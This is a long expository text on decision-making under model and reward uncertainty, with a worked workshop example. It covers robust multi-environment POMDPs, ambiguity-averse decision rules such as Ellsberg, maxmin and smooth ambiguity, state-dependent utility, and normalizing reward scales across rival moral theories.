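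A wrong prior does limited damage in the workshop, because one payment for A or B reveals θ as long as b is neither 0 nor 1. The prior therefore affects only the choice of the first product. If b is the right probability, an owner who starts with the wrong product loses |18b − 8|, the difference between the two plans' values. At b = 0.5 that is 1 out of 14. The prior would matter for longer if payments were noisy, and throughout if the owner never saw them.

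### Planning without choosing a prior

*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) studies a planner who has a finite list of models and chooses not to assign them probabilities. In the paper's example, several experts disagree about how an endangered bird population responds when conservationists control feral cats, and the planner does not want to favour any expert.

A multi-environment POMDP is a list of n POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations. They can differ in their transition probabilities, observation probabilities, reward functions and starting distributions. One of them is true and stays true. The planner wants the policy with the best worst case:

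max over π of [ min over i of Vᵢ(π) ]

Here Vᵢ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π in model i. The comparison makes sense only if reward has the same scale in all n models.

Bovy and colleagues turn the list into a single POMDP. Its states are pairs (s, i), where i is the number of the true model, so the state space is S × [n], with [n] standing for the numbers 1 to n. It works as follows:

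1. The problem begins in a state (⊥, i), where ⊥ means that no ordinary state exists yet.
2. The planner takes a dummy action, which earns nothing and reveals nothing. The starting distribution of model i then determines s.
3. From then on, model i supplies the transitions, observations and rewards in every state (s, i), and i never changes.
4. Every reward is model i's reward divided by γ, which cancels the discounting from the extra step. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 becomes 11.1, and one more step of discounting brings it back to 10.

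The state is augmented as before, with i in place of θ, but the starting belief can be any distribution over the n labels. Bovy and colleagues call the result an adversarial-belief POMDP and prove that its best worst-case value equals that of the original list of models. Allowing nature to choose a mixture doesn't reduce this value, because a policy's value under a mixture is a weighted average of its values under the n models and so can't be lower than the lowest of them.

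The problem is also a game between the planner and nature. Nature chooses i at the start, and its later moves have no effect. The game is "one-sided" because nature sees everything while the planner sees only her observations. Nature may know the planner's policy, including any probabilities in it, but must choose i before her random choices are drawn. This makes it less dangerous than a customer who picks his valuation after seeing the product.

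A robust policy may need to randomise. Bovy and colleagues give a one-step example with two actions and two models. The first action earns 1 in one model and −1 in the other, and the second action does the reverse. Either action alone guarantees only −1, while choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an average of 0. An ordinary POMDP with a fixed prior always has a best policy that does not randomise, so solving one for some well-chosen prior isn't enough to find the robust policy. At a prior of 1/2, every policy in this example is worth 0, including the ones with a worst case of −1.

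### The workshop in the worst case

If the owner sees the payments, these are her useful plans:

| Plan | Total under θ1 | Total under θ2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A or B depending on the payment | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| B, then A or B depending on the payment | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| C twice | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Among these plans, choosing C twice has the best worst case, but she can do better by randomising. If she starts with A with probability p and with B otherwise, her expected total is 10 + 10p under θ1 and 16 − 8p under θ2. Both equal 13⅓ at p = 1/3.

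The least favourable prior gives θ1 the probability b that minimises the value of the owner's best plan. Starting with A is worth 8 + 12b and starting with B is worth 16 − 6b. The minimum is at b = 4/9, where both are worth 13⅓ and C twice is worth 12. No plan earns more than 13⅓ on average against this prior, so none can guarantee more.

Bovy and colleagues solve both sides in general with a pair of linear programs. One finds the probabilities over the planner's α-vectors that maximize the lowest total, and the other finds the belief at which the highest α-vector is lowest. The programs are duals, so their optimal values are equal.

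An owner who only learns that the least favourable prior is 4/9 doesn't have a robust plan. At that prior, starting with A and starting with B are equally good, so she might always start with A, which would make her worst case 8. She also needs the probabilities 1/3 and 2/3.

If she doesn't see the payments, the most she can guarantee is 12, by making C twice. Every b from 0.25 to 0.6 is then least favourable, because C has the highest average payment throughout that range.

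### When only rewards differ and nothing is learned

The case of unseen payments follows a general rule. Suppose the models differ only in their rewards and the planner gets no feedback about θ. By the theorem about mean reward functions, a policy's average value under any distribution b over the candidates is then its value with the average reward function R̄_b. This value is linear in b. It is also linear in the probabilities of reaching each state and taking each action, which the planner can mix by randomising over policies. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the maximum and the minimum can therefore change places:

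max over π of [ min over θ of V_θ(π) ] = min over b of V\*(R̄_b)

V\*(R̄_b) is the best value any policy can reach under the reward function R̄_b. The robust value is thus the optimal value under the least favourable average reward function.

In the workshop, V\*(R̄_b) is twice the largest of 10b, 8(1 − b) and 6, and its minimum is 12. If C paid only 4, the minimum would be at b = 4/9, where A and B both average 40/9 a week. The owner could then guarantee 80/9 (about 8.9) by choosing once at random between making A twice, with probability 4/9, and making B twice, with probability 5/9, whereas making C twice would guarantee only 8.

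So a planner without feedback can still replace the candidates with an average reward function, but she has to solve for the weights, and the solution may require her to randomise.

### What robust planning costs

For larger problems, Bovy and colleagues adapt an existing POMDP solver that keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value function and improves them by searching forward from one belief. Between searches, their version replaces that belief with the worst one according to the lower bound. It stops when the two bounds are nearly equal at this worst belief.

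In the workshop example, suppose the solver starts with only the plans that repeat one product, and searches first from b = 0.5. It finds the plan that starts with A. The worst beliefs are then between 1/4 and 1/3, where the plans found so far are worth at most 12. Searching from 0.3, the solver finds the plan that starts with B, which is worth 14.2 there. The worst belief is now 4/9, where no other plan improves on 13⅓.

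One of their test problems has an unknown reward function in all but name. A robot moves around a grid of rocks. Sampling a good rock earns 10 and sampling a bad one costs 10. The robot knows how many rocks are good but not which, and it can check a rock from a distance, less reliably from further away. On a 3 × 3 grid with one good rock, the results were:

| Rocks | Value if the robot knows the good rock | Robust value | Value after assuming the wrong rock | Time to solve each case separately | Time for the robust policy |
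|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.31 to 17.65 | 15.55 | −1.35 to −0.84 | 20 s | 42 s |
| 3 | 15.88 to 17.60 | 14.17 | −0.88 to −0.41 | 44 s | 775 s |
| 4 | 17.17 to 18.07 | 14.37 | −1.35 to −0.45 | 44 s | 2,841 s |

With five rocks, the solver did not finish within the one-hour limit. With two rocks on a 4 × 4 grid, it took 131 seconds when the rocks were near the robot's starting point and 1,589 seconds when they were far away.

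The robust policy loses fairly little performance compared with a policy that knows which rock is good. The comparison with a policy based on a wrong assumption exaggerates the benefit of robustness, because a robot that is certain which rock is good has no reason to check. A planner with a uniform prior over the rocks would also check, but the experiments do not include one. They therefore show that accounting for the uncertainty improves performance, but not how much a planner gains by not committing to a single prior.

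In the bird problem, the solver finished five of seven instances within an hour when the experts disagreed only about what observers would see, two when they disagreed only about how the population changes, and one when they disagreed about both.

Bovy and colleagues also used the rock problem to compare two ways of representing the same uncertainty. The quality of each rock can be part of an ordinary state, with a starting belief that is left open, or each possible good rock can define its own model. Separate models were faster in five of seven instances, according to the detailed timings and the appendix, although the main text states the opposite. Bovy and colleagues suggest that separate models are faster because the solver can skip a whole model with one check once that model's probability is zero.

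### Averaging the models away

Most decision makers who face an open prior simply choose one. They can then average the models into a predictive probability. If μ(m) is the prior probability of model m, the predictive probability of an event E is

Σ μ(m) m(E)

In one of Marinacci's examples, a 70-year-old smoker looks up his risk of a heart attack in the next ten years. Five medical websites give him 25%, 25%, 27%, 50% and 53%. If he gives each website the same weight, his predictive probability is 36%. If he gives each distinct answer the same weight, it is 38.75%. He might prefer the second method if he suspects that the two websites with the 25% answer use the same formula. If he cares only about averages, he would pay up to 36 or 38.75 to insure against a loss of 100, depending on the method.

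Averaging also loses information. Marinacci compares two sets of models for a state that is either s1 or s2. One set contains a model in which s1 is certain and a model in which s2 is certain. The other contains many models that all give s1 a probability very close to 1/2. With an even prior on each set, both have a predictive probability of exactly 1/2. (This requires the second set to extend equally far on both sides of 1/2, whereas Marinacci's formula extends to one side only.)

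The difference matters once the decision maker can observe one draw and act on the next. In the first set, the second draw always matches the first. In the second set, if the probabilities lie within 0.01 of 1/2, it matches about 50.007% of the time. The predictive probability for a single draw is the same in both sets, but the probabilities for pairs of draws differ. An owner who maximises her expected total can therefore safely average the models as long as she averages their predictions about whole histories, as planning with a belief does.

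With long enough histories, she can even recover the prior from the predictive probability. Marinacci cites a result that this is possible if the models are linearly independent, meaning no model is a weighted sum of the others, even with negative weights. A finite list of models meets this condition over infinite sequences if each model is stationary and its long-run frequencies converge to its probabilities.

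### Ellsberg's urn

Some people object to averaging even for a single choice. In a problem Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in an unknown proportion. With a uniform prior over the 61 possible numbers of green balls, each colour has a predictive probability of 1/3. Someone who maximises expected utility is then indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, just as she would be if she knew there were 30 balls of each colour. Marinacci doubts that this is plausible, given how different the information is in the two cases.

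Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or green" than on "red or green". No single probability distribution fits both choices. The first requires red to be more likely than black, and the second requires the reverse, because both bets include green.

A maxmin decision maker, in the theory of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, keeps a set of priors and values each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. If her set allows any number of green balls from 0 to 60, she makes both of the popular choices:

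| Bet | Predictive probability | Lowest probability | Average of √probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.577 |
| Black | 1/3 | 0 | 0.542 |
| Black or green | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.816 |
| Red or green | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.807 |

The planner in a multi-environment POMDP applies the same rule to the set of all distributions over the listed models. A smaller set makes the planner less cautious. If the workshop owner is sure only that b lies between 0.5 and 0.7, she should start with A, which is worth at least 14.

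A serious weakness of maxmin is that it uses no information about which candidates are plausible beyond what went into drawing up the set. Suppose the owner adds a third candidate to her list, a customer who pays 0 for A, 0 for B and 6 for C. If nature may choose any distribution over the list, her best guarantee falls to 12 and she should make C twice, however unlikely she thinks this customer is. With a prior, she could give him a probability of one in a thousand and hardly change her plan.

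### Smooth ambiguity aversion

The last column of the table uses a rule between averaging and maxmin, which Peter Klibanoff, Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005. The decision maker has a single prior μ over models, but she applies a function φ to the expected utility U(a, m) in each model before she averages:

V(a) = Σ μ(m) φ(U(a, m))

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, such as a square root, she dislikes options whose expected utility varies from model to model. She can still be neutral towards risks with known chances, unlike the risk-averse owner, who takes the square root of her actual total.

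Marinacci illustrates the rule with two coins. One has landed heads about half the time in many tosses, and nobody has tossed the other. With a uniform prior over the second coin's bias, heads has a predictive probability of 1/2 for both. If φ is the square root, a bet that pays 1 on heads is worth √0.5, or about 0.707, with the tested coin and 2/3 with the untested one. The decision maker therefore values the bet on the untested coin as much as a bet with a known 44% chance of winning. If she then tosses that coin 20 times and sees ten heads, the figure rises to about 49%, because the biases that remain plausible are closer together.

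The rules compare as follows for the workshop with observed payments and a prior of 1/2. Here φ applies to the expected total under each θ, and the owner treats her own coin toss as a known risk.

| Rule | Probability of starting with A | Expected total under θ1 | Expected total under θ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 1 | 20 | 8 |
| Smooth, φ(x) = √x | 2/3 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| Smooth, φ(x) = −1/x | 0.42 | 14.2 | 12.7 |
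| Maxmin, all priors | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

The more sharply φ bends, the closer the owner comes to the maxmin plan.

Marinacci proves that, under certain conditions, the smooth rule's solution also maximises ordinary expected utility with a "tilted" prior. The tilted prior multiplies each μ(m) by the slope of φ at that model's expected utility and rescales, so it gives more weight to models in which the chosen option does badly. With the square root, the slopes at 16.7 and 10.7 change the owner's probability for θ1 from 1/2 to 4/9, the least favourable prior. She behaves like someone who is more pessimistic than she really is. (At 4/9, starting with A and starting with B are tied, so the tilted prior permits her mixture without singling it out.)

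To use the rule, the owner still needs both a prior and φ. Marinacci treats φ as a personality trait, like risk aversion, that researchers could measure in laboratory experiments with urns and then use in other problems.

### Uncertainty about how the world works

The owner first works out a plan's value under each θ, such as (20, 8) for starting with A, and then reduces these values to one number. Averaging, maxmin and the smooth rule differ only in how they reduce the values.

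Amarante (2005), in *States, Models and Information*, argues that nearly every theory of choice under uncertainty has this form. He proves that, under a few axioms about preferences, a decision maker chooses as if she first computed the expected utility of each option f under every model m in a set M, which gives a function on M for each option, and then ranked these functions.

Amarante concludes that people face two kinds of uncertainty, about which state obtains and about how the world works. He thinks Savage's theory covers only uncertainty about the state. In Ellsberg's problem, for example, the information that 30 balls are red describes the urn, not the ball someone will draw. His main result is that people with coarse information about M either still rank options by expected utility or face many events to which they can't assign a probability.

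A modeler can include the composition of the urn in the state, as the central bank did with its unknown coefficients, so that "how the world works" becomes part of the state. But the enlarged state also needs a probability distribution. If she is unsure of that distribution, she has a new set of models, each one a different prior over θ, and Amarante's distinction applies again to these priors.

### Plans that people abandon halfway

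A decision maker who updates a single prior by Bayes' rule never has a reason to abandon her best plan, because the plan already allows for the ways her beliefs can change. If she starts with a set of priors instead, she may later have a reason to abandon it.

Suppose someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn and will announce whether it is green before a maxmin bettor chooses between two bets. One pays 1 for black or green, and the other pays 1 for red or green. Before the announcement, she prefers "black or green" because its chance of winning is known to be 2/3, while the chance for "red or green" might be only 1/3. She then hears that the ball is not green. Depending on the urn's composition, the chance of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. If she updates every prior in her set and again compares the bets by their worst cases, she switches to "red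 or green".

Economists call this dynamic inconsistency, and it can give information negative value. If she foresees the switch, she knows that waiting for the announcement leaves her with a worst case of 1/3, while choosing now gives her 2/3. She would therefore pay to bet before hearing it, whereas a decision maker with a single prior never pays to avoid free information.

The workshop's robust plan has a similar problem. Before the coin toss, it guarantees 13⅓ on average. Suppose the coin tells the owner to start with A. If she reconsiders now, the plan guarantees her only 8, while C twice would give her 12, and tossing the coin again looks better still. She gets the benefit of the plan only if she follows the coin without reconsidering. Bovy and colleagues avoid the issue by evaluating the whole policy once, at the start. This suits a program that will carry out its instructions, but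 a person might find it harder to stick to the policy.

Another way to restore consistency is to enlarge the set of priors until it is rectangular, meaning that any probabilities in the set for the announcement can be combined with any for what follows it. In Ellsberg's problem, the chance of "not green" is between 1/3 and 1, and so is the chance of red given "not green". Allowing every combination puts the overall chance of red anywhere from 1/9 to 1. The worst-case probability is now 0 for "black or green" and 1/3 for "red or green", so the bettor prefers "red or green" both before and after the announcement. She becomes consistent only by discarding the one thing she knew for certain, that exactly a third of the balls are red.

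### One unknown model or a new one every week

Rectangularity is also central to robust MDPs, where a planner guards against a range of transition probabilities. Bovy and colleagues note that most algorithms for them assume that the uncertainty is independent across states or across state-action pairs. The worst-case probabilities for one state or pair then do not restrict those for another, so the planner can work backwards and take the worst case separately at each step.

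The workshop example shows where the name comes from. A pays 10 or 0, and B pays 8 or 0. The four combinations are the corners of a rectangle, but the owner's list contains only two opposite corners. A rectangular method would add the other two, including the customer who pays nothing for either product, and the owner's guarantee would fall from 13⅓ to 12. In general, a finite list of complete models is not rectangular, and Bovy and colleagues warn that methods that assume rectangularity can be much too cautious for such lists.

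A related assumption lets nature choose a new model at every step. Bovy and colleagues cite two earlier papers that make this assumption for robust POMDPs with finite lists of models. In their own problem, one unknown model applies throughout.

The difference grows with the length of the contract. Suppose it lasts ten weeks and the customer's row is fixed. If the owner starts with B, she earns 0 and then 10 a week under θ1, for a total of 90, or 8 every week under θ2, for a total of 80. She can guarantee 80 without flipping a coin. If nature can pick a new row every week, last week's result doesn't help her predict this week's, and the most she can guarantee is 6 a week from C, or 60 in total. If she plans for the customer's taste to change when it is fixed, she earns 60 and never finds out what he likes.

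The right assumption depends on what the unknown represents. A fixed row suits a customer with settled tastes. If his tastes drift and the owner has some idea how often, she can model θ as a Markov chain. Letting nature choose again every week makes sense only when she cannot rule out any pattern of change.

### A prior over priors

An owner who is unsure of b can also put a prior on b. Suppose one consultant tells her that θ1 has probability 0.7 and another tells her 0.3. If she trusts them equally, her overall probability is 0.5. If she is unsure how much to trust each, she can put a distribution on w, the weight of the first consultant, and her overall probability becomes 0.3 + 0.4 × E[w]. She can add as many levels as she likes. For a single customer, each level affects her plan only through an average, so all the levels together are equivalent to a single probability.

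Bayesians answer that the regress never starts, because maximising expected utility requires only one distribution over hidden states, and any prior over priors provides one. Bayesians in the tradition of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti add that a prior describes the odds at which a person would bet rather than estimating some further fact, so the question "what is the probability that my prior is right?" has no clear meaning.

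The extra level does help when there are several customers. Suppose the consultants' numbers are rival estimates of how common θ1 is in the market, and the owner trusts them equally. If her first customer turns out to be θ1, her probability that the next one is also θ1 rises from 0.5 to 0.58, because the first consultant now looks more credible. If she had been sure that half of all customers are θ1, it would have stayed at 0.5. In both cases she still has a single prior over the whole series of customers.

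Critics accept the arithmetic but object to where the numbers come from. The owner had no good grounds for choosing b, and she now needs grounds for choosing the average of w. The calculation ends the regress but gives her no new evidence. She may also have no settled betting odds. If she would refuse both sides of a bet on θ1 at any odds between 0.4 and 0.6, a prior of 0.5 is more precise than her opinion.

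The objection is fair, but it applies to the alternatives too. An owner who uses maxmin has to justify why her set of priors runs from 0.5 to 0.7 and not from 0.4 to 0.7. With the wider set, which includes 4/9, she should toss a coin instead of starting with A. An owner who uses the smooth rule has to decide whether to treat the valuations or the consultants' opinions as the models. Suppose she trusts the consultants equally, φ is the square root and she plans to start with A. The plan is worth 3.65 if she applies φ to the two valuations and 3.73 if she applies it to the two consultants' opinions, whereas ordinary expected utility gives 14 either way. Even an owner who allows every prior assumes that her list of possible valuations includes the true one.

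The owner can sometimes make the decision without settling on an exact prior. She only needs to know whether b is above or below 4/9, which in the consultants' case depends on whether she gives the first consultant a weight of more than about 36%. If every weight she finds reasonable is on the same side of that threshold, she does not have to choose among them.

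## Comparing the scales of different reward functions

The threshold of 4/9 for the owner's prior is correct only if the 10 in one row of her table and the 8 in the other are in the same unit. They are if the numbers are payments in money. But suppose she wants to please the customer, and the numbers are satisfaction ratings that she got by asking people who like A for one row and people who like B for the other. Each row shows how one kind of customer compares the three products, but she can't tell from the table whether 8 points for one kind are worth more than 10 points for the other.

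Multiplying a single reward function by 3 multiplies every policy's expected total reward by 3, so the best policy stays the same. But when several reward functions share a state space, scaling them by different amounts can change which policy is best.

### Prior times scale

Write V_θ(π) for the expected total of policy π under candidate θ, in that candidate's own units, and k_θ for the positive number that converts those units to a common scale. The reward in the augmented state (s, θ) is then k_θ R(s, a; θ). For a given θ, the constant k_θ multiplies the whole expected total. Averaging over the prior gives the policy's value:

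Σ b₀(θ) × k_θ × V_θ(π)

This assumes that the feedback rule stays the same when the scales change. If rescaling also changed what the owner saw, C would show 6 points for one kind of customer and a different number for the other, and she could tell the two kinds apart by making C.

The prior and the scale appear only as a product. Dividing each product by the sum of all of them gives numbers that add up to 1:

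b̃(θ) = b₀(θ) k_θ ÷ Σ b₀(θ′) k_θ′

A planner with prior b₀ and scales k therefore ranks all policies exactly as a planner with prior b̃ and no rescaling would.

Suppose the owner multiplies the θ2 row by c, gives each row a probability of 1/2, and sees no feedback. Her expected ratings per week are 5 for A, 4c for B and 3 + 3c for C:

| c | A | B | C | Best product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 4.5 | A |
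| 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 | C |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | C |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 15 | B |

A is best if c is below 2/3, C if it is between 2/3 and 3, and B if it is above 3. These thresholds match the earlier ones for the prior, because b̃(θ1) = 1/(1 + c) is 0.6 at c = 2/3 and 0.25 at c = 3. If her first product can reveal θ, as before, she should start with A when c is below 5/4 and with B when it is above.

Someone who watches her start with B can't tell whether she gives θ1 a probability of 0.4 and leaves the ratings unscaled, or has an even prior and multiplies θ2's points by 1.5. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because Bayes' rule multiplies b₀(θ) and b̃(θ) by the same likelihoods. Two owners who differed in this way would therefore keep making the same choices after any feedback.

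*Servant of Many Masters* (2017) derives the same sum from a different problem. One agent acts for two principals, each with their own utility function and beliefs about the world. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for both of them. The paper proves that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it is optimal for a single POMDP in which a weighted coin flip, hidden from the agent, determines at the start which principal's model applies. The weights take the place of the prior, but they express how much each principal counts rather than uncertainty about which one exists.

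An earlier paper, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), points out that these weights also change over time in a way that resembles Bayesian updating. Suppose two principals have equal weights, and one gave rain a probability of 0.8 while the other gave it 0.4. If it rains, their weights become 2/3 and 1/3. The agent then puts more effort into satisfying the better forecaster, even though it has learned nothing about whose wishes matter more.

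### Adding a constant

Adding a constant d to every reward under one candidate doesn't change the ranking of policies if the number of steps is fixed. Over T undiscounted steps, it adds b₀(θ) × d × T to the value of every policy. If the owner adds 5 to each rating in the θ2 row, the expected total of every two-week plan rises by 5.

The constant matters if her choices affect how long the problem lasts. Suppose she sees no feedback, may cancel the second week for a value of 0, and subtracts 15 from each rating in the θ2 row. Making C again is now worth 6 − 7.5 = −1.5, so she cancels, but with the original table she would continue. The constant would also matter if she could influence the customer's taste, because she would try to move him to the row with the larger constant.

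Decision rules other than maximizing expected total reward are sensitive to added constants even when the horizon is fixed. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) plans for the worst case over a set of plausible reward functions, and notes that adding a constant to a reward function then changes the best plan. In the workshop with feedback, the robust plan was to start with A with probability 1/3. Adding 5 to each θ2 rating raises that probability to 8/9, because low reward under θ2 is now less of a concern. To correct for this, the paper measures each candidate's reward relative to the reward that candidate gives a reference outcome.

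### The man whose wife is ill

Economists call the confusion of prior and scale the problem of state-dependent utility, because the same prize can be worth more in one state than in another. The best-known example is in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987), which Karni retells. A man loves his wife, who will die without an operation that he thinks she has an even chance of surviving. He can choose to receive $100 if she survives or $100 if a coin lands heads. He may prefer the first bet, because $100 would mean little to him if she died.

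Suppose $100 is worth 1 to him if she lives and 0.2 if she dies. Betting on her survival is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The coin bet is worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.3. He would find the bet on her survival as attractive as a known 83% chance of winning $100. An observer who assumed that money is always worth the same to him would conclude that he thinks she has an 83% chance of surviving. This is the value of b̃ for her survival, 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1).

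In Savage's theory, a consequence is supposed to have the same value in every state. Aumann objected that nothing in this case qualifies as a consequence in that sense. Savage admitted that the difficulty was serious, but he saw his theory as a framework for fitting many decisions and accepted some departure from common sense in using it. He was willing to imagine that "the lady dies medically and yet is restored in good health to her husband".

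Karni finds it far-fetched that people do this when they make decisions. He blames the way both men set up the problem, because "the wife dies" is both a state and a consequence. He builds the states from two actions, operating and not operating, and two consequences, so there are four:

| Action | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operate | lives | lives | dies | dies |
| Do not operate | lives | dies | lives | dies |

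The husband is sure that she will die without the operation, which rules out s1 and s3. In s2 the operation would save her, and in s4 no existing treatment would. Karni then adds an imaginary treatment that always saves her. Savage's strange sentence becomes reasonable, because in s4 she would die under every existing treatment but live under this one.

The husband can now imagine that his wife receives the new treatment while he bets on whether the operation would have worked. She lives whether he wins or loses, so both his bets pay $100 in a life he shares with her. If he thinks the operation had an even chance of working, he should be indifferent between this bet and the bet on the coin. His answer would reveal his probability without distortion from grief.

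However, the treatment doesn't exist. If it did, giving it to the wife could rule out the operation, and nobody could then settle a bet on how the operation would have gone. Karni accepts that the exercise relies on what the husband says he would choose. The exercise also assumes that $100 with a living wife is worth the same to him in s2 and s4. This is more plausible than the assumption it replaces, but his bets still cannot test it.

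Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains why the difficulty is general. For any two sets of positive probabilities p and q,

p(s) × u(x) = q(s) × [p(s) ÷ q(s)] × u(x)

An observer can replace the probability p with another probability q and multiply the utility in each state s by p(s) ÷ q(s). Every option keeps the same expected utility, and the person's choices satisfy Savage's axioms under either description. Savage's theorem gives a unique probability only if one assumes that utility does not depend on the state.

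Baccelli uses an example from earlier work on currencies. Suppose two currencies have equal value if an event happens, but the second is worth twice as much as the first if it does not. Someone whose bets in the first currency imply a probability of 1/2 for the event will make bets in the second that imply 1/3. There is no special reason to treat either currency as the one with constant value.

Most decision theorists hold that a person's choices can reveal beliefs and values separately only if the person can influence which state occurs. For example, the husband might pay for a better surgeon, and the amount he would pay for each extra percentage point in his wife's chance of survival shows how much he values her life. The workshop owner cannot influence the state, because θ is fixed before she acts. Baccelli argues that, under certain assumptions, influence over the state is sufficient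 but not necessary, and that the problem of separating beliefs from values is less severe for theories other than expected utility.

### Knowing the result but not its worth

An owner who doesn't know whether A will earn 10 or 0 is uncertain about what her action causes. But she could know exactly how the customer will react and still not know how much his reaction should count. Bradley and Drechsler call this second kind of uncertainty ethical uncertainty, where "ethical" covers whatever matters to the agent, not only morality. Someone choosing between a Porsche and a Ferrari may not know how fast each one goes, which is a fact about the cars that she can include in the state. Or she may know every specification of both cars but be unsure whether speed matters more than safety.

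This second kind of uncertainty can also go into the state if there are facts about what is good, because the decision maker can treat them like any other hidden facts. Bradley and Drechsler object that such facts are much harder to establish than material ones, so she is unlikely to have precise probabilities for them. If value instead depends only on her own preferences, and she knows those, there is no pure value uncertainty to represent.

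A third view treats ethical uncertainty as uncertainty about somebody's tastes. This suits the workshop, where the customer's taste is a fact about him, but it suits some other choices less well. In Bradley and Drechsler's example, a person is deciding whether to take up the violin or fencing, and she will learn to appreciate whichever she practises. A reward parameter that stays fixed whatever she does would misdescribe her choice. Bradley and Drechsler also consider the view that some value uncertainty remains even when all the facts are known. They think ordinary expected utility can handle this uncertainty if it is mild. If it is severe, they recommend using a set of utility functions, but leave open how to choose between options with such a set.

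Putting a prior on c does not resolve the unknown scale, because the best choice can depend on whether the owner holds θ1's or θ2's points fixed. Suppose she thinks c is either 0.5 or 8, with equal probability, and sees no feedback. If she holds θ1's points fixed and multiplies θ2's by c, the average multiplier is 4.25, so she should make B. If she instead holds θ2's points fixed and multiplies θ1's by 1/c, which is either 2 or 1/8, the average multiplier is 1.0625. That is equivalent to c = 0.94, so she should make C, even though her beliefs about the exchange rate are the same. To average over scales, she first needs a unit whose value does not depend on c.

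### Proposals for a common scale

The main proposals can lead to different plans even in the workshop. With an even prior and informative feedback, the owner should start with A if c is below 1.25 and with B if it is above:

| What the rule makes equal for both customers | c | First product |
|---|---|---|
| C minus the worst product | 1 | A |
| Average minus worst | 1.14 | A |
| Variance over the three products | 1.21 | A |
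| Best minus worst (the range) | 1.25 | A or B |
| Best minus average | 1.40 | B |
| Best minus C | 2 | B |

Bovy and colleagues assume that the reward functions in their list are already on an appropriate scale. They warn that the robust policy may be biased towards the model of an expert who uses large rewards, and suggest that experts calibrate their numbers against a common scale.

The direction of the bias depends on the sign of the rewards. If the owner multiplies the θ2 row by 10, θ1 becomes the worst case under every plan, so a robust planner always starts with A and neglects the customer with the large rewards. A planner who maximises the expected total would start with B. If an expert assigns large penalties instead, that expert's model becomes the worst case, which produces the effect that Bovy and colleagues describe.

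Calibration works when the experts share a unit. In the endangered bird problem, they disagree about how the population will respond, so they can all use the number of surviving birds as that unit. Experts who disagree about how much a bird is worth compared with the cost of saving it have no shared unit, so they would have to agree on a scale before they could calibrate.

**A shared reference.** The planner can instead assume that the difference in value between two particular outcomes is the same under every candidate reward function. This gives the candidates a common unit, whereas fixing the value of a single outcome would set only the zero point.

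The objection is that the choice of reference can determine which option is chosen. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* makes this point about moral uncertainty, where someone divides her belief among several moral theories. She weights an option's value under each theory by the theory's probability and adds the results, as the workshop owner does. The paper's example compares total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, with average utilitarianism, which divides that sum by the number of people. If the two are scaled to agree about worlds with one person, the stakes in a world of billions are far higher under total utilitarianism, which then determines nearly every choice that affects the size of the population. If they are scaled to agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism determines nearly all of those choices.

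A defender can reply that some comparisons are uncontroversial, and that where the candidates really agree, their agreement should set the scale. The paper allows for this but shows that the result can be hard to accept. Suppose utilitarianism and a near-absolutist theory agree on the value of saving a life, but the near-absolutist theory also makes a lie as bad as losing 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Someone who gives the near-absolutist theory a probability of one in a million should then refuse to lie even to save billions of people.

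Ted Lockhart proposed scaling moral theories so that the distance between the best and worst options is the same in each. Economists call the corresponding rule for people's utilities the zero–one rule. Equalizing the ranges prevents a theory from gaining influence just by using large numbers, but it ignores everything between the extremes.

*Statistical normalization methods* objects to range normalization with the case of Sophie, who has 1% credence in a theory that forbids all lies and 99% in a form of utilitarianism bounded by ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. If utilitarianism's range covers twenty billion units and her family counts for five, saving them is worth one four-billionth of that range, while the difference between lying and telling the truth spans the absolutist theory's whole range. Range normalization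 therefore implies that she should tell the truth unless her credence in the absolutist theory is below about one in four billion.

**Equal variances.** The same paper favours equalising the variance of each theory over the options. Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli had suggested that any such rule is arbitrary because others are just as reasonable. Sen's alternative in effect equalised the distance from the average to the worst option, and Sepielli's the distance from the best option to the average. The paper argues in reply that a good rule should give equally probable theories an equal say, and that some rules clearly do not. For example, suppose four options are worth 0, 0, 0 and −8 under one theory, and 0, 0, 0 and 8 under another. The best option is 2 above the average in the first theory and 6 above it in the second, so Sepielli's alternative gives the first theory three times the scale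 of the second.

One argument for variance measures a theory's say by its distance from complete indifference. With n options, a theory is a point in n-dimensional space, and indifferent theories give every option the same value. The nearest indifferent theory gives every option the theory's mean m, so the distance is

√[ Σ (value of option i − m)² ]

For a fixed number of options, this is proportional to the standard deviation. The argument depends on using Euclidean distance. Using the largest single difference instead leads back to equal ranges.

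Another argument is based on voting power, here meaning how much a small increase in a theory's probability would improve the resulting decisions by that theory's own standard. Normalising by variance is the only method that gives all theories equal voting power in this sense. If voting power is instead measured by how often the increase changes the decision, regardless of how much the change matters, the argument favours equalising the average gap between pairs of options.

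The main objection to equal say is that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, so if little is at stake according to some theory, the calculation should reflect that. The paper's authors disagree about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare. They defend it as a way to limit the influence of fanatical theories, or to make choices when there is no true exchange rate between theories.

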